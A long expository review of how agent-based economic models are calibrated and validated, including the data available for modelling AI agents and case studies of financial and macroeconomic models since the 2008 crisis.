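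Bayesian methods need many runs. Fagiolo and colleagues also point out that if the data contain little information about a parameter, the shape of the result may come mostly from the prior. A narrow range for *p* is therefore informative only if the prior was much wider. Economists were slow to adopt approximate Bayesian computation. Steinbacher, Raddant and colleagues knew of no economic application when they published *Advances in the agent-based modeling of economic and social behavior* in 2021, although ecologists used the method widely. Two years later, a team used it for a model of half a million people in the New York area during the pandemic.

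### Surrogate models

All these methods require running the model many times. Suppose a model has four unknown parameters and each run takes one minute. Trying ten values of each parameter gives 10,000 combinations, and running each combination with 20 random seeds takes 200,000 runs. This would take one computer 139 days. Adding a fifth parameter with ten values would increase the time to almost four years.

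A surrogate model is a fast statistical approximation of the slow simulation. The modeller might run 500 well-spread combinations of parameter values with 20 seeds each, which takes about a week, and fit a surface that predicts the mismatch *J* from those values. A computer can evaluate this surface millions of times with little computation. The modeller then runs the full simulation at the most promising point, adds the result to the sample, refits the surface and repeats. Choi and Choi report that surrogates can cut the number of full runs by orders of magnitude.

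A surrogate can be wrong between the runs it was fitted to. If those runs are widely spaced, a smooth surface could blur a sharp threshold, such as the one in Nagaraj and Lee's contagion model, so the final estimate needs checking with the full model.

### Which methods recover known values?

Researchers can test a calibration method on simulated data. They choose parameter values, run the model once, treat the output as real data, and check whether the method finds those values. Platt compared the Bayesian method of Grazzini and colleagues with the method of simulated moments and two measures that compare patterns in time series. He tried two search algorithms for each of the non-Bayesian methods.

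The table shows the distance between the true and estimated parameters in three of his tests, with the better of the two searches. The trading model is Brock and Hommes's well-known 1998 model, in which traders switch between strategies according to past profits.

| Test | Unknown parameters | Bayesian | Simulated moments | Better pattern measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical time-series model | 5 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
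| Trading model | 2 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Trading model | 4 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Platt concludes that Bayesian estimation clearly performs best, but his results support this only for the statistical models. In the trading model, its lead was tiny with two unknown parameters and disappeared with four. The trading model was the only one of his four simple test models that included traders, and even it tracks the shares of a few trader types rather than individual agents.

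He then applied the Bayesian method to a much larger model of the UK housing market, which has about 100 parameters. When four parameters were unknown, the method estimated them reasonably well. When 19 were unknown, 11 estimates missed the true value by less than 15% of the range he had searched, and five missed by more than 35%. Guessing the middle of every range would put about six of the 19 within 15% if the true values were spread evenly. Platt did not try the other methods on this model, so the test does not show whether Bayesian estimation is the best choice for large agent-based models.

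*No Free Lunch when Estimating Simulation Parameters* (Carrella, 2021) reports a broader test of nine algorithms on 41 models, 21 of them agent-based. No algorithm was consistently best. Random forests, a regression method, were the most successful, but gave the best estimate for only 77 of 226 parameters. The simple method of keeping the closest 10% of simulation runs was best for two, and it failed to estimate 32 parameters that another algorithm estimated fairly well.

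Carrella scored accuracy on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. Switching from the median algorithm to the best one raised the score by 0.23 on average, while running the model four times as many times raised it by only 0.04. Ten of the 21 agent-based models had at least one parameter that no algorithm could recover. Some algorithms also understated the uncertainty in their estimates. For 85 parameters, the 95% ranges from one neural-network method contained the true value less than 80% of the time.

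The two studies don't contradict each other, because they have no method in common. Carrella left out algorithms that search for the best fit because testing them takes so many runs. Testing five of them on 500 artificial datasets, with 1,000 runs per search, would take 2.5 million runs, whereas the algorithms he did test can all share the same 1,000 runs. He advises repeating this kind of test for every new model, which seems sound given how much the results varied. But the test always assumes that the model is correct, since the model itself produced the data, while real data come from a world that the model only approximates.

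### When is a model data-driven?

A model can have carefully calibrated parameters and still not describe any particular economy. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona therefore call a model data-driven if it meets either of two criteria, and most data-driven if it meets both. The first is that the modeller takes at least one characteristic of every individual agent, such as each household's income, from micro-data (records of individual people or firms). The second is that the model's output tracks a real series over time, so that a simulated recession occurs in the same year as the real one. A model that matches only averages or stylised facts does not qualify.

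Schelling's segregation model fails both parts of the standard, although it was inspired by real cities. The pricing simulations and the AI Economist also fail both. Trott and colleagues' pandemic simulation meets the standard, because they modeled actual states and compared the output with recorded deaths and unemployment. Meng and Chen's estimates from fund filings describe the market as a whole, so they would not be enough on their own to meet it.

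To make the server model data-driven in both ways, a modeller would start each simulated agent on the server its real counterpart was using, then compare the simulated and real loads at each step. Tracking a real series is difficult when important quantities are hidden, such as how old each agent's information is. Particle filters can help by running many copies of the simulation and giving more weight to those whose output stays close to the observations, which gradually reveals plausible values for the hidden quantities.

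Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona say that assembling the starting values can take more code than the model itself. When a country lacks some of the data, they suggest using figures from a similar country, and in their experience this barely affects the totals. This works because many countries collect comparable statistics, but modellers of AI agents have much less data to substitute.

### What data exist for AI agents?

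Steinbacher and colleagues list surveys, social media, phone records, censuses and laboratory experiments as sources of data on human agents. The main sources for AI agents are interaction logs, repeated trials and market records.

Logs can record what information each agent had, which other agents it contacted and when it acted. A company that runs a fleet of agents can therefore measure the age of the agents' information, the number of links between them and *p*. Outsiders usually can't, because companies seldom publish such logs. Moltbook is an exception, but reply rates on a social network may reveal little about how agents trade or share servers.

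Repeated trials are easier with AI agents than with people. Steinbacher and colleagues note that time and money limit the size of experiments with human subjects. A researcher can give an AI agent the same task a thousand times and clear its memory after each attempt.

Such trials can measure the correlation between agents' errors. Suppose two agents answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 20% wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 40 questions. If both are wrong on 120, the correlation is

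(0.12 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5.

With 1,000 questions, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.03 in either direction, so 0.5 would be clear evidence of shared errors. But a test that mixes very easy and very hard questions will show a high correlation even between unrelated systems, because both get the hard ones wrong. The measurement also applies only to the versions tested, and a correlation from routine questions may not hold in a market panic.

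Market records cover decisions made with real money, but they usually show what someone bought or sold, not whether an AI system made the choice. Researchers have to infer that from indirect signs, as in the study of German petrol stations and Meng and Chen's estimate of the AI share.

| Parameter | Best available source | Measured or guessed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of agents that reconsider; age of their information | The operator's logs | Measurable by the operator |
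| Correlation between agents' errors on set tasks | Repeated trials | Measurable for a given version |
| Correlation between their errors in a crisis | Trials that imitate a crisis | Mostly guessed |
| Chance that a known attack spreads from one agent to another | Trials on an isolated copy of the system | Measurable |
| Chance that a new kind of attack spreads | Comparison with known attacks | Guessed |
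| Share of trades that AI systems decide | Indirect signs in market records | Inferred, with large uncertainty |
| Frequency of faults that hit every agent at once | Past incidents | Guessed |

Rare events are the hardest to measure. Nagaraj and Lee assume that a common shock occurs in 3% of episodes. If an operator observed 100 episodes without a shock, that would be only weak evidence against this figure, because a 3% risk per episode leaves about a 5% chance of seeing none.

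## How is a calibrated model tested?

A test compares a calibrated model with something the calibration did not guarantee it would match. The table lists the main tests, roughly from easiest to hardest to pass.

| Test | What a pass shows |
| --- | --- |
| Experts find the behaviour rules plausible | The rules contain no obvious mistakes |
| The model reproduces stylised facts | The rules are one possible explanation of those facts |
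| Simulated series resemble real ones | The model matches movements over time, not only averages |
| The causal structure agrees with the data | Variables affect one another in the same directions as in reality |
| Forecasts of new data beat a simple benchmark | The model captures something that lasts beyond the data behind it |
| The model predicts the effect of an intervention | It can guide decisions of that kind |

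### Plausible rules

Experts can judge whether a rule resembles what real decision-makers do. Fagiolo and colleagues report that economists have also used laboratory experiments with people to check the rules in small models. Nobody can test every rule separately in larger models, so modellers often take rules from management research or studies of firms.

These checks catch mistakes such as a seller that raises its price when unsold goods pile up. They reveal little about the collective outcome. In Schelling's model, each household's behaviour would look reasonable to an estate agent, yet the households together can produce segregated neighbourhoods.

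### Why matching stylised facts is weak evidence

Robert Axtell and Joshua Epstein proposed a scale for how well a model agrees with data. A level 0 model is a caricature, and a level 1 model shows the right general patterns. Level 2 requires numerical agreement with totals for the whole economy, and level 3 requires it for individual agents too. According to Fagiolo and colleagues, economics journals expect at least level 1, which modellers usually reach by reproducing stylised facts.

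Very different models can reproduce the same facts. Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta (2007), in *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, give the example of Nelson and Winter's 1982 model, which reproduces the paths of output, capital, labour and wages. Conventional growth models also reproduce them, but with quite different assumptions about how firms behave.

The two servers show the same problem. Suppose the busier server averages about 54 jobs. This happens if about one agent in seven reconsiders at each step and chooses the server that was emptier one step ago. It also happens if all hundred agents ignore the loads and toss a coin at every step. Fresher data would help in the first case but not in the second.

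Windrum and colleagues suggest making the test harder by requiring the model to match many facts at once and by allowing only behaviour rules supported by independent evidence.

### Measuring the distance between two series

Models that produce the same average can still differ in the order of events. Francesco Lamperti's Generalized Subtracted L-divergence, or GSL-div, compares the patterns in a simulated series with those in a real one. It divides the values in each series into ranges, five by default, and replaces each value with a symbol for its range. It then counts how often each "word", or sequence of consecutive symbols, appears, using progressively longer words. Finally, it measures how much the word frequencies differ between the two series and combines the results for all word lengths.

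For the servers, two symbols are enough: A when server A is busier and B when server B is. Suppose the busier server changes at every step in the operator's records. A and B each appear half the time in both the records and the coin-toss model, so one-letter words don't distinguish them. But the records contain only the two-letter words AB and BA, while the model produces AA, AB, BA and BB equally often.

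Lamperti's measure builds on a distance by Jianhua Lin, which in its basic form is

*L* = 2*H*(*m*) − *H*(*p*) − *H*(*q*).

Here *p* and *q* are the two sets of word frequencies, *m* is their average, and *H* is entropy, calculated with logarithms to base 2. *L* ranges from 0, when the frequencies are identical, to 2, when the sets have no words in common. For the two-letter words, *L* = 2 × 1.81 − 1 − 2 = 0.62. The delayed-information rule comes closer to the records, because under it, which server is busier changes in most steps.

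Lamperti tested the measure on 45 simple statistical models, none of them agent-based. Each model in turn generated the data that stood in for real observations, and the test was whether the measure could identify that model among others of its type. The percentages that Fagiolo and colleagues report amount to 39 successes, compared with 28 for the mean squared error, a standard measure of fit. The lead was smallest for series whose volatility suddenly changed, where the measure succeeded eight times out of 12 and the mean squared error seven, which is a drawback for anyone studying crises.

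### Comparing causes

Two models can also produce similar series for opposite reasons. Lending and output might rise together because loans pay for production, or because firms borrow more when business is good. Limiting loans would reduce output in the first economy but perhaps not in the second. Guerini and Moneta (2016), in *A Method for Agent-Based Models Validation*, therefore compare causal structures. They describe both the real and the simulated economy by the equation

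*Y<sub>t</sub>* = *BY<sub>t</sub>* + *Γ*<sub>1</sub>*Y*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + … + *Γ<sub>p</sub>Y*<sub>*t*−*p*</sub> + *ε<sub>t</sub>*.

*Y<sub>t</sub>* lists variables such as output and unemployment in period *t*. The matrix *B* contains their effects on one another within the same period, the *Γ* matrices contain the effects of their earlier values, and *ε<sub>t</sub>* contains independent shocks.

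Ordinary regression can predict *Y<sub>t</sub>* from its past, but many different versions of *B* fit the result equally well. To choose between them, Guerini and Moneta apply a search algorithm to the part of each variable that the past does not explain. One such algorithm checks which of these unexplained parts remain related when the others are held constant, and infers the direction of cause and effect from this. It assumes no causal loops within a period and no unmeasured variable that drives two of the measured ones.

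One test compared a well-known macroeconomic model, "Schumpeter meeting Keynes", with US data for 1959–2014. Depending on the estimation method, 65–80% of the estimated effects had the same sign in the model and the data, and 59–73% agreed in both sign and size. Random signs would match about half the time. Scores for rival models would make these figures easier to judge, but Fagiolo and colleagues mention such a comparison only as a possible next step.

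In *Calibration and Validation of Macroeconomic Simulation Models*, Martinoli, Moneta and Pallante (2022) drop the assumption that there are no causal loops, but they then cannot tell which shock is which. They also choose the model's parameters by how well its causal structure matches that of US data. Because they judge the chosen versions against the same data, a good final score is not an independent test.

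### Forecasts and interventions

An out-of-sample forecast predicts data that the modeller has not used. It needs a benchmark, such as the rule that next quarter's inflation will equal this quarter's. If the model misses inflation by 0.8 percentage points on average and the rule misses by 0.6, the model has failed, however realistic its agents are. Windrum and colleagues observed in 2007 that economists using agent-based models attempted such forecasts less often than they reproduced past data. Since then, some models have passed such tests and others have failed.

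A good forecast does not require an understanding of causes. Someone who has noticed that the two servers usually alternate as the busier one can predict the next load without knowing why. A short intervention would show whether the agents react to loads or toss coins, which the average load could not. Suppose the operator lets the agents act one at a time with current information. The busier server should soon have no more than 51 jobs if the agents react to loads, but will still average 54 if they toss coins.

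Martinoli and colleagues argue that a model meant for policy should count as valid only if it predicts the effects of policy. Their protocol estimates those effects from past data, which is a less demanding test than predicting what a policy change will do and then making the change.

### What should count as validation?

Windrum and colleagues compare three approaches to using evidence. They object that indirect calibration, which relies on stylised facts, may not rule anything out if those facts are very general.

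Claudia Werker and Thomas Brenner first use evidence about the parameters to give each one a range, which is wide where data are poor. They then keep the versions of the model most likely to have produced the observed outcomes, and expect the real system to have the features that these versions share. But if every version was wrong from the start, those features may be errors too. Modellers using this approach may also be tempted to leave out whatever nobody has measured.

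In history-friendly modelling, researchers build a model of a particular industry from its records and check whether the model reproduces the industry's history. A 1999 model by Malerba and colleagues follows the computer industry from mainframes to personal computers. Windrum and colleagues object that it mainly represents one company, IBM, and that many combinations of parameters could lead to the same history. They also point out that history happens only once, so nobody knows whether it was typical. If a model reproduces the real history in 5% of runs, the model may be wrong, or the industry may have taken an unlikely path.

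In *Alternative Approaches to the Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, Moss (2008) rejected the idea that a model must approximate a hidden process behind the data. He knew of no model that had correctly forecast a sudden episode of volatility, and concluded that forecasting was the wrong purpose. He preferred companion modelling, a French approach in which the people the model represents help design and check it.

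One of Moss's examples is a model of farming in a river catchment in northern Thailand. Over 20 runs, the simulated mix of crops matched satellite maps with 80% accuracy. The poorest farmers kept getting poorer in the simulation, which seemed less realistic and led the researchers to reconsider the role of credit. If participants disagree about how their community works, Moss would accept a different model for each view and let them discuss the differences.

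Participants can correct rules that an outsider would get wrong, but their approval does not show whether the model predicts the collective outcome correctly. A trader might confirm a rule without knowing whether a thousand traders following it would cause a crash. Checking the rules this way is harder for AI agents, because developers can explain what they intended an agent to do but need trials to find out what it does.

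Fagiolo and colleagues argued in a 2017 review that statistical tests can show that a model is bad but never that it is correct. They also noted that the newer methods, including those of Lamperti and of Guerini and Moneta, use only totals for the whole economy. If companies shared logs of individual AI agents, researchers could run level 3 tests.

### Collapses that have never happened

If a model predicts a 10% chance of collapse each year, the chance of *n* years in a row without one is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. This is 5.2% for 28 years and 4.7% for 29, so it takes 29 years without a collapse to reject the prediction at the usual 5% threshold.

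| Predicted chance of collapse per year | Quiet years needed |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Long before then, new AI systems would have replaced the ones in the model. Watching 29 markets for one year would be equivalent only if they collapsed independently, which is unlikely if their traders use the same AI models.

Shorter periods still provide some evidence. Suppose someone finds two models equally credible, one predicting a 10% annual chance of collapse and the other 1%. After ten years without a collapse, the probability that the 10% model is right falls from 50% to 0.349/(0.349 + 0.904) = 28%. A collapse in the first year would instead raise it to 91%.

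These calculations assume that the risk is the same every year. Moss warns that a "50-year event" does not have a reliable 2% chance each year, because such events may be absent for centuries and then come in clusters. Suppose half of all 29-year periods have an annual risk of 20% and the other half have none. The average annual risk is still 10%, but the chance of 29 years without an event is about 50% instead of 4.7%.

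Researchers can get evidence sooner by testing the steps that lead to a collapse. In Meng and Chen's model, AI investors make similar errors, the errors move prices, and prices change what companies are worth. Each step should also occur on a small scale on ordinary days. If one never does, the model no longer explains the crash it predicts. Even if they all occur, they may work differently in a panic.

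Near misses also provide evidence. If the model also predicts near misses, such as market falls that stop halfway, at an average of one a year, the chance of seeing none in three years is *e*<sup>−3</sup>, or 5%, so the test takes three years instead of 29. Near misses support the predicted collapse only if the same mechanism would cause both, so investigators need to find out what started and stopped each fall.

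Small experiments with real AI agents can test a mechanism directly, but the results may not hold for larger groups. In Nagaraj and Lee's contagion model, an infection with a 30% chance of spreading across each link tends to die out among agents with two links each, but it can spread widely in a larger fleet whose agents have four.

Modellers can also register their forecasts, stating the probability, the deadline and what would count as a collapse. This stops them from adjusting the model or the definition afterwards. Forecasts of rare events would still take a long time to test, but modellers could build up a record much sooner by forecasting more common events.

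### The tests that models of AI agents have faced

Few of the models described so far have undergone the harder tests. Trott and colleagues compared their pandemic simulation with later data, but its agents represent governments. Zheng and colleagues tried a learned tax schedule on people, which partly tested an intervention. Meng and Chen's "out-of-sample" runs were further simulations, and Nagaraj and Lee's runs only verify their equations.

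*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a program that plans production with a market of 140 firms in a simulated economy of 150 sectors, then explains why the result proves little. The score combines 11 kinds of loss, including shortages and inequality, so lower is better. In ten training worlds, the planner averaged 0.102 and the market 0.307. In five holdout worlds, reserved for testing, the planner scored 0.110 and the market 0.313. All 44 automatic checks passed.

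The market had little chance against the planner, because the program assigns firms to sectors at random and firms cannot move into empty ones. On average this leaves about 59 of the 150 sectors without a firm (150 × (149/150)<sup>140</sup>), and the world that Fernández Salguero examined had 61. The planner supplies every sector and gives priority to essential goods, and the score penalises shortages of those goods. The code also sets the planner's rights violations to zero, and it marks some of the 44 checks as passed without testing anything.

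The holdout worlds are not very new either, since four of the five belong to families that appear in training. The planner also won in all 100 additional worlds, but those worlds came from the same generator and gave it the same advantages.

Fernández Salguero claims substantial evidence that the program calculates correctly and partial evidence for the comparison within the simulation. He claims no evidence that the results match real data or would hold for actual policy, and describes external validation as "intentionally absent". He suggests registering tests in advance, or freezing the code and having an independent team design hidden tests. Another proposal is to calibrate the model only to data from before a past fuel crisis, then predict the shortages, queues and prices that followed. This would be easier than forecasting a future crisis, because the modeller would already know the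 outcome, but it would not require waiting for one.

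## What is the record of agent-based models in finance and macroeconomics since 2008?

Central banks and regulators began to take agent-based models seriously after the 2008 financial crisis, because their standard tools had given little warning of it. Modellers have since simulated margin calls, housing bubbles, flash crashes, chains of bank failures and whole national economies. One forecast, published before the outcome was known, came within one percentage point of it. Most of the other results explain past events or explore hypothetical ones.

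### What the crisis exposed

In 2006, the US Federal Reserve used its macroeconomic model to estimate the effect of a 20% fall in house prices. The answer was "Not much", according to *Macroeconomics from the Bottom Up*, a page by the Institute for New Economic Thinking.

Farmer and Foley (2009), in *The economy needs agent-based modelling*, argued that policymakers had only two types of model, both unsuited to a crisis. Statistical models, fitted to past data, forecast well for a few quarters, but only while the economy behaves much as before. Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models assume that households and firms plan rationally and that the economy settles down again after each outside shock. The versions in use left out banks and derivatives to keep the mathematics manageable.

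*Using Agent-Based Models for Analyzing Threats to Financial Stability* (Bookstaber, 2012), written for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, criticized the tools that risk managers use. The most widely used, value at risk, estimates from past price movements how much a portfolio could lose at a given probability. It therefore treats a crisis as an extreme case of ordinary price movements. Stress tests also relied on history, and the International Monetary Fund cited reassuring test results shortly before Iceland's banking system collapsed. Bookstaber argued that in a real crisis the danger comes from what firms do to one another, for example when they sell in a hurry or withdraw funding.

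Farmer and Foley hoped that governments could use an artificial economy to compare policies, such as tax cuts and public spending. They thought useful forecasts were possible in principle but ambitious, and they warned that modellers still often guessed the agents' rules. Bookstaber wanted models that could find weak points and compare rescue measures without much historical data. Such models would be useful in a new kind of crisis, but relying so little on historical data also makes them hard to test against the past.

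### A margin call on a small balance sheet

Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos (2009), in *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility*, showed how a loan can force even a careful investor to sell. Leverage is the value of an investor's assets divided by the investor's own money. A bank that lends against those assets limits the investor's leverage. If a falling price pushes leverage above the limit, the bank makes a margin call, and the investor must repay part of the loan, usually by selling assets.

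Suppose a fund has $20 million of its own and borrows $80 million to buy shares worth $100 million. Its leverage is 5, the most its bank allows. Each $1 million of sales lowers the share price by 0.1%. Then bad news lowers the price by 2%.

| Round | Fall in price | Shares after the fall ($m) | Own money ($m) | Most the bank allows ($m) | Forced sale ($m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 98.0 | 18.0 | 90.0 | 8.0 |
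| 2 | 0.8% | 89.3 | 17.3 | 86.4 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.29% | 86.2 | 17.0 | 85.2 | 1.0 |

The sales shrink from round to round, and the price ends up about 3.2% lower instead of 2%. For a fund at its limit *L*, the forced sale in each round is

sale = (*L* − 1) × value of holdings × percentage fall in price.

A fund without loans has *L* = 1 and never has to sell. If the fund in the example had a leverage of 10, with $10 million of its own and $90 million borrowed, the same bad news would lower the price by about 6.4% and cost the fund half of its own money.

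The simulation by Thurner and colleagues has ten funds that buy only when an asset's price is below its true value, and that differ in how aggressively they buy. Noise traders make up the rest of the market, and outside investors move money towards funds that have recently done well. When the funds could not borrow, price changes stayed close to a bell curve. With a leverage limit of 10, large falls became far more common, and crashes often followed ordinary changes in the noise traders' demand.

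Thurner and colleagues used an exponent *γ* to measure how often large falls occur, where the chance of a fall greater than *R* is proportional to *R*<sup>−*γ*</sup>. If *γ* is 3, a fall twice as large is one-eighth as likely. US shares have a *γ* of about 3, and the model reproduced this at a leverage limit of about 7.5. They give 7.5 as the US limit for trading shares but say the match may be a coincidence.

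Leverage also tended to rise by itself, because funds that borrowed more earned more in quiet times and attracted more investors. Cautious banks did not always help. When every bank lowered its leverage limit after volatile periods, funds had to sell at the worst moment, and more of them defaulted if maximum leverage was between 7 and 15.

The margin call is a term of a contract, so the modellers did not have to guess how frightened investors behave, though they did choose how a fund responds to the call. They concede that the feedback would disappear if funds never sold into a falling market and handed their shares to the bank when they failed. The result also requires funds and noise traders to have similar weight in the market, because much richer funds stop prices from falling far and much poorer ones hardly affect prices. The model therefore shows only that the feedback is possible,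 but its central rule is unusually well grounded.

*Regulatory Medicine Against Financial Market Instability* (2010) extends the model to compare regulations. *Agent-based modeling at central banks*, a 2025 survey by Borsos, Carro and colleagues, reports that in this line of work by Kerbl, a ban on short selling (betting on a fall in price) reduced volatility but made extreme losses more likely, while a transaction tax reduced crashes but increased volatility. Only a mandatory limit on risk both reduced volatility and made trading easier.

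Farmer describes a simpler successor with one bank and one fund. The bank follows Basel II, the international banking rules in force before the crisis, and borrows more when recent prices have been calm. When the bank measures risk over the industry's usual two-year window, prices and leverage rise slowly and then crash in a cycle of about ten years. The cycle continues even without outside shocks if the bank is large enough or takes enough risk.

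### Housing bubbles

A group led by Axtell, Farmer, Geanakoplos and Peter Howitt built a much more detailed model of the housing market in Washington, D.C. It simulates between 10,000 and 100,000 households, which decide each month whether to rent, buy or sell. Buyers expect recent price trends to continue for a while, and sellers start with a high asking price and cut it until the house sells. Households start with incomes and wealth that match data for 1997.

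The researchers set each group of parameters from separate records, such as census data on housing budgets and estate agents' price quotes, to avoid tuning the model to the bubble. They then ran the simulation from 1997 to 2010 and compared nine features of the simulated market with the real one. The simulated bubble peaked too early and rose slightly too high. Simulated home ownership was about 60%, compared with 65–70% in reality, and the researchers lacked good data on rents.

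The program received the actual interest rates, migration and lending standards for each year, so its result was not a forecast made in 1997. Farmer acknowledges that these inputs strongly influenced the result. A fairer test would compare the program's accuracy with that of a simple statistical model given the same inputs, but he reports no such comparison.

The researchers also reran the simulation, holding one input constant at a time. The bubble almost disappeared when banks kept their 1997 lending standards, but only shrank when interest rates stayed at their higher initial level. This suggests that looser lending contributed more than falling interest rates, although the ranking depends on how strongly the simulated buyers respond to each.

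Researchers at the Bank of England adapted the model in 2016, adding landlords who buy houses to let and a separate rental market. They used it to test limits on the size of mortgages relative to a borrower's income or the value of the house. Borsos and colleagues report that such limits dampen cycles in lending and house prices in this model and its successors for other countries. The limits affect first-time buyers more than other households, and limits on owner-occupiers can also change rents. Because these models all derive from the same earlier one, their similar results are weaker evidence than similar results from independently built models would be. A more detailed Hungarian model represents all four million of the country's households.

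### Flash crashes

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Researchers have since simulated such flash crashes by modelling the order book, an exchange's list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. The exchange's matching rules are public, and modellers can base their simulated traders on classes seen in market records, such as market makers and high-frequency traders. They still have to decide how each class behaves when prices move further than usual.

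Differences in how often traders make decisions can be enough to cause a crash. Suppose sellers reconsider every second, while the investors willing to buy from them reconsider once a minute. For most of that minute, the sellers have only the buy orders already in the order book, and the price may fall a long way before new buyers arrive. In a 2015 model by Bookstaber and colleagues, such mixed decision speeds made extreme price movements more likely. In a 2018 Bank of England model by Kårvik and colleagues, flash crashes became more frequent as high-frequency traders got faster.

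Both studies support circuit breakers, which pause trading after large price movements and give slower investors time to respond. But in Meng and Chen's simulated market, slowing trade made extreme losses worse because fast AI traders withdrew. The two findings concern different rules and different traders, so a regulator would need to know how AI traders react to a pause before applying either finding to them.

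Borsos and colleagues credit these order-book models with reproducing heavy tails, volatility clustering and the way correlations in returns fade over time. Many other market models reproduce some of the same facts, so it would be more useful to compare the orders that each simulated class of trader sends during a crash with those that the real class sent.

### Austria, Canada and the euro area

Sebastian Poledna and colleagues built an agent-based model of the Austrian economy at a scale of one to one, using several sets of official data to set its starting conditions. In 2023 they published a comparison of its forecasts with those of a DSGE model and a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each variable from past values of all of them. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona conclude that the agent-based model was competitive with both in forecasting data it had not used. It can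 also forecast each industry separately, so it would still have some value if it only matched the other models' forecasts for the whole economy.

Hommes and Poledna later added a mechanism by which financial trouble feeds back into the economy, and applied the model to the euro area. According to Borsos and colleagues, its forecasts for the 2007–08 financial crisis, the European debt crisis and the COVID-19 recession were generally significantly better than those of the standard models. Each forecast used only earlier data, but the modellers already knew that a financial crisis had occurred when they designed the mechanism. Farmer wrote more cautiously in 2025 that it was still an open question whether such models could outperform mainstream ones.

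Farmer reports that his group's model for Oxford's research programme predicts about as accurately as mainstream models. He also mentions that the group later found a mistake in the model's treatment of government debt, which meant that nobody paid for the government's borrowing. If a model can forecast that well with such a mistake, its accuracy is weak evidence that all its parts are correct, and similar forecasting records cannot settle which model is right.

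The Bank of Canada adapted the Austrian model to study inflation after the pandemic. Reviews of this work order the causes differently. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona put the cost of materials first, then expectations of further inflation, then demand from firms as the economy reopened. Borsos and colleagues cite a study with the same model that traces the origin of the inflation to a surge in demand when restrictions ended in mid-2020. The studies may define the causes or the starting date differently, but the discrepancy is a reason to be cautious about using the model to determine what caused inflation.

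### A forecast before the outcome

On 8 May 2020, Anton Pichler and colleagues in Oxford predicted that UK output would fall by 21.5% in the second quarter because of the pandemic. The official figure was eventually 22.1%. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, who worked on the forecast, report that it was more accurate than those of most public and private institutions.

The modellers first estimated the direct effect of the lockdown on each industry, using US data on how closely people in each occupation work together, an Italian list of essential industries, and a 2006 US study of how a flu epidemic would change demand. They then simulated the economy day by day. An industry whose supplier had closed could keep producing until its stocks ran out, and then its own customers would start to run short.

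The forecast depended heavily on which inputs each industry needs to keep producing. Suppose a steelworks can get 95% of its usual iron and all its energy, but its canteen operates at 10%. A standard model with a fixed recipe assumes that every input is indispensable, so steel output would fall to 10%. The Oxford group asked industry experts which inputs each of 52 industries could do without for two months. With their answers in the model, the canteen no longer limits production and steel output falls only to 95%. A later review by the group found that this change was essential to the forecast's accuracy, and that luck had helped in a few places.

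The forecast was a real test because nobody could adjust the model to fit the outcome. But it was easier than predicting a recession from scratch, since the lockdown was already in force and more than five weeks of the quarter had passed. The match in total output is also only one result, although Farmer reports reasonably good predictions for individual industries and for the following year.

Farmer concedes that the program is hardly an agent-based model, because its industries make no decisions. The program's success is better evidence for careful simulation of supply chains than for any theory of how agents behave.

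### System-wide stress tests

An ordinary stress test applies a bad scenario to each bank and calculates its losses separately. A system-wide test also calculates how the banks' responses affect everyone else. Suppose two copies of the fund from the earlier example, each with a leverage of 5, own the same shares. Testing them separately with a 2% fall in price would show that each loses $2 million. But both funds then have to sell, which lowers the price further and triggers more sales. The price eventually falls by about 6.5%, and each fund loses $5.8 million.

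Real versions include insurers, pension funds and clearing houses as well as banks, and track losses through unpaid loans, forced sales and lost funding. Several studies surveyed by Borsos and colleagues found that banks active in both interbank lending and the securities market are central to passing shocks on. The Bank of England's 2023 exercise involved real firms, including hedge funds and insurers. In an exercise like this, firms can say how they would respond, so the modeller has less to guess, though they might respond differently in an actual panic.

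System-wide tests start from actual balance sheets and apply actual limits on borrowing and capital. But they estimate what would happen in a given scenario, so nobody can check the estimated total loss unless something similar happens. Smaller market falls can at least show whether firms sell the assets the test predicted.

### What the credible cases share

The table compares the six cases on three features that might explain their credibility.

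| Case | Main rules fixed by contract or regulation? | Real starting values? | Forecast published before the event? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leveraged funds | Yes, the margin call | No | No |
| Washington housing | Partly, through lending standards | Yes | No |
| Flash crashes | Partly, through exchange rules | Sometimes | No |
| Austrian economy | Few | Yes | No, tested on past data |
| UK lockdown | Partly, through legal restrictions | Yes | Yes |
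| System-wide stress tests | Many | Yes | No, conditional scenarios |

Fixed rules make a mechanism harder to dismiss, because a critic cannot simply say that the modeller invented the behaviour. But the leverage model shows that fixed rules are not enough to produce accurate numbers, and the Austrian model forecasts competitively with few such rules.

The three models that tracked actual economies (Washington, Austria and the UK) all used real starting values, which makes these the strongest candidate for a common feature. Farmer says the UK model's results depended mostly on the starting values and little on the free parameters. Starting values determine who owes money to whom and who will run out of supplies first, and guesses about behaviour cannot replace that information. Someone modelling AI traders could look up the margin rules, but would rarely have the traders' balance sheets.

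The UK model's forecast provided the clearest evidence, but it was the only one made in advance, so advance forecasting cannot be what the credible cases have in common.

The UK and Washington models also took the main cause as an input, which the table does not show. The input was a lockdown in the UK model and a change in lending in the Washington model, and the simulations worked out the consequences. In none of the six cases did a model forecast a crisis before it began.

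Six cases is a small sample, and enthusiasts chose most of them. Farmer's review concentrates on his own work, and Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona openly select success stories, so failed forecasts are less likely to appear in either.

### The dispute with mainstream economists

Critics object that agent-based models have so many free parameters that a modeller can reproduce almost any history without finding its cause. Farmer replies that mainstream models have the same problem. A standard central-bank model has at least 40 or 50 parameters, but quarterly statistics since the Second World War provide only about 300 observations. These are largely redundant, and one of his students was able to compress the usual data series into about 500 bytes, roughly the length of a short paragraph.

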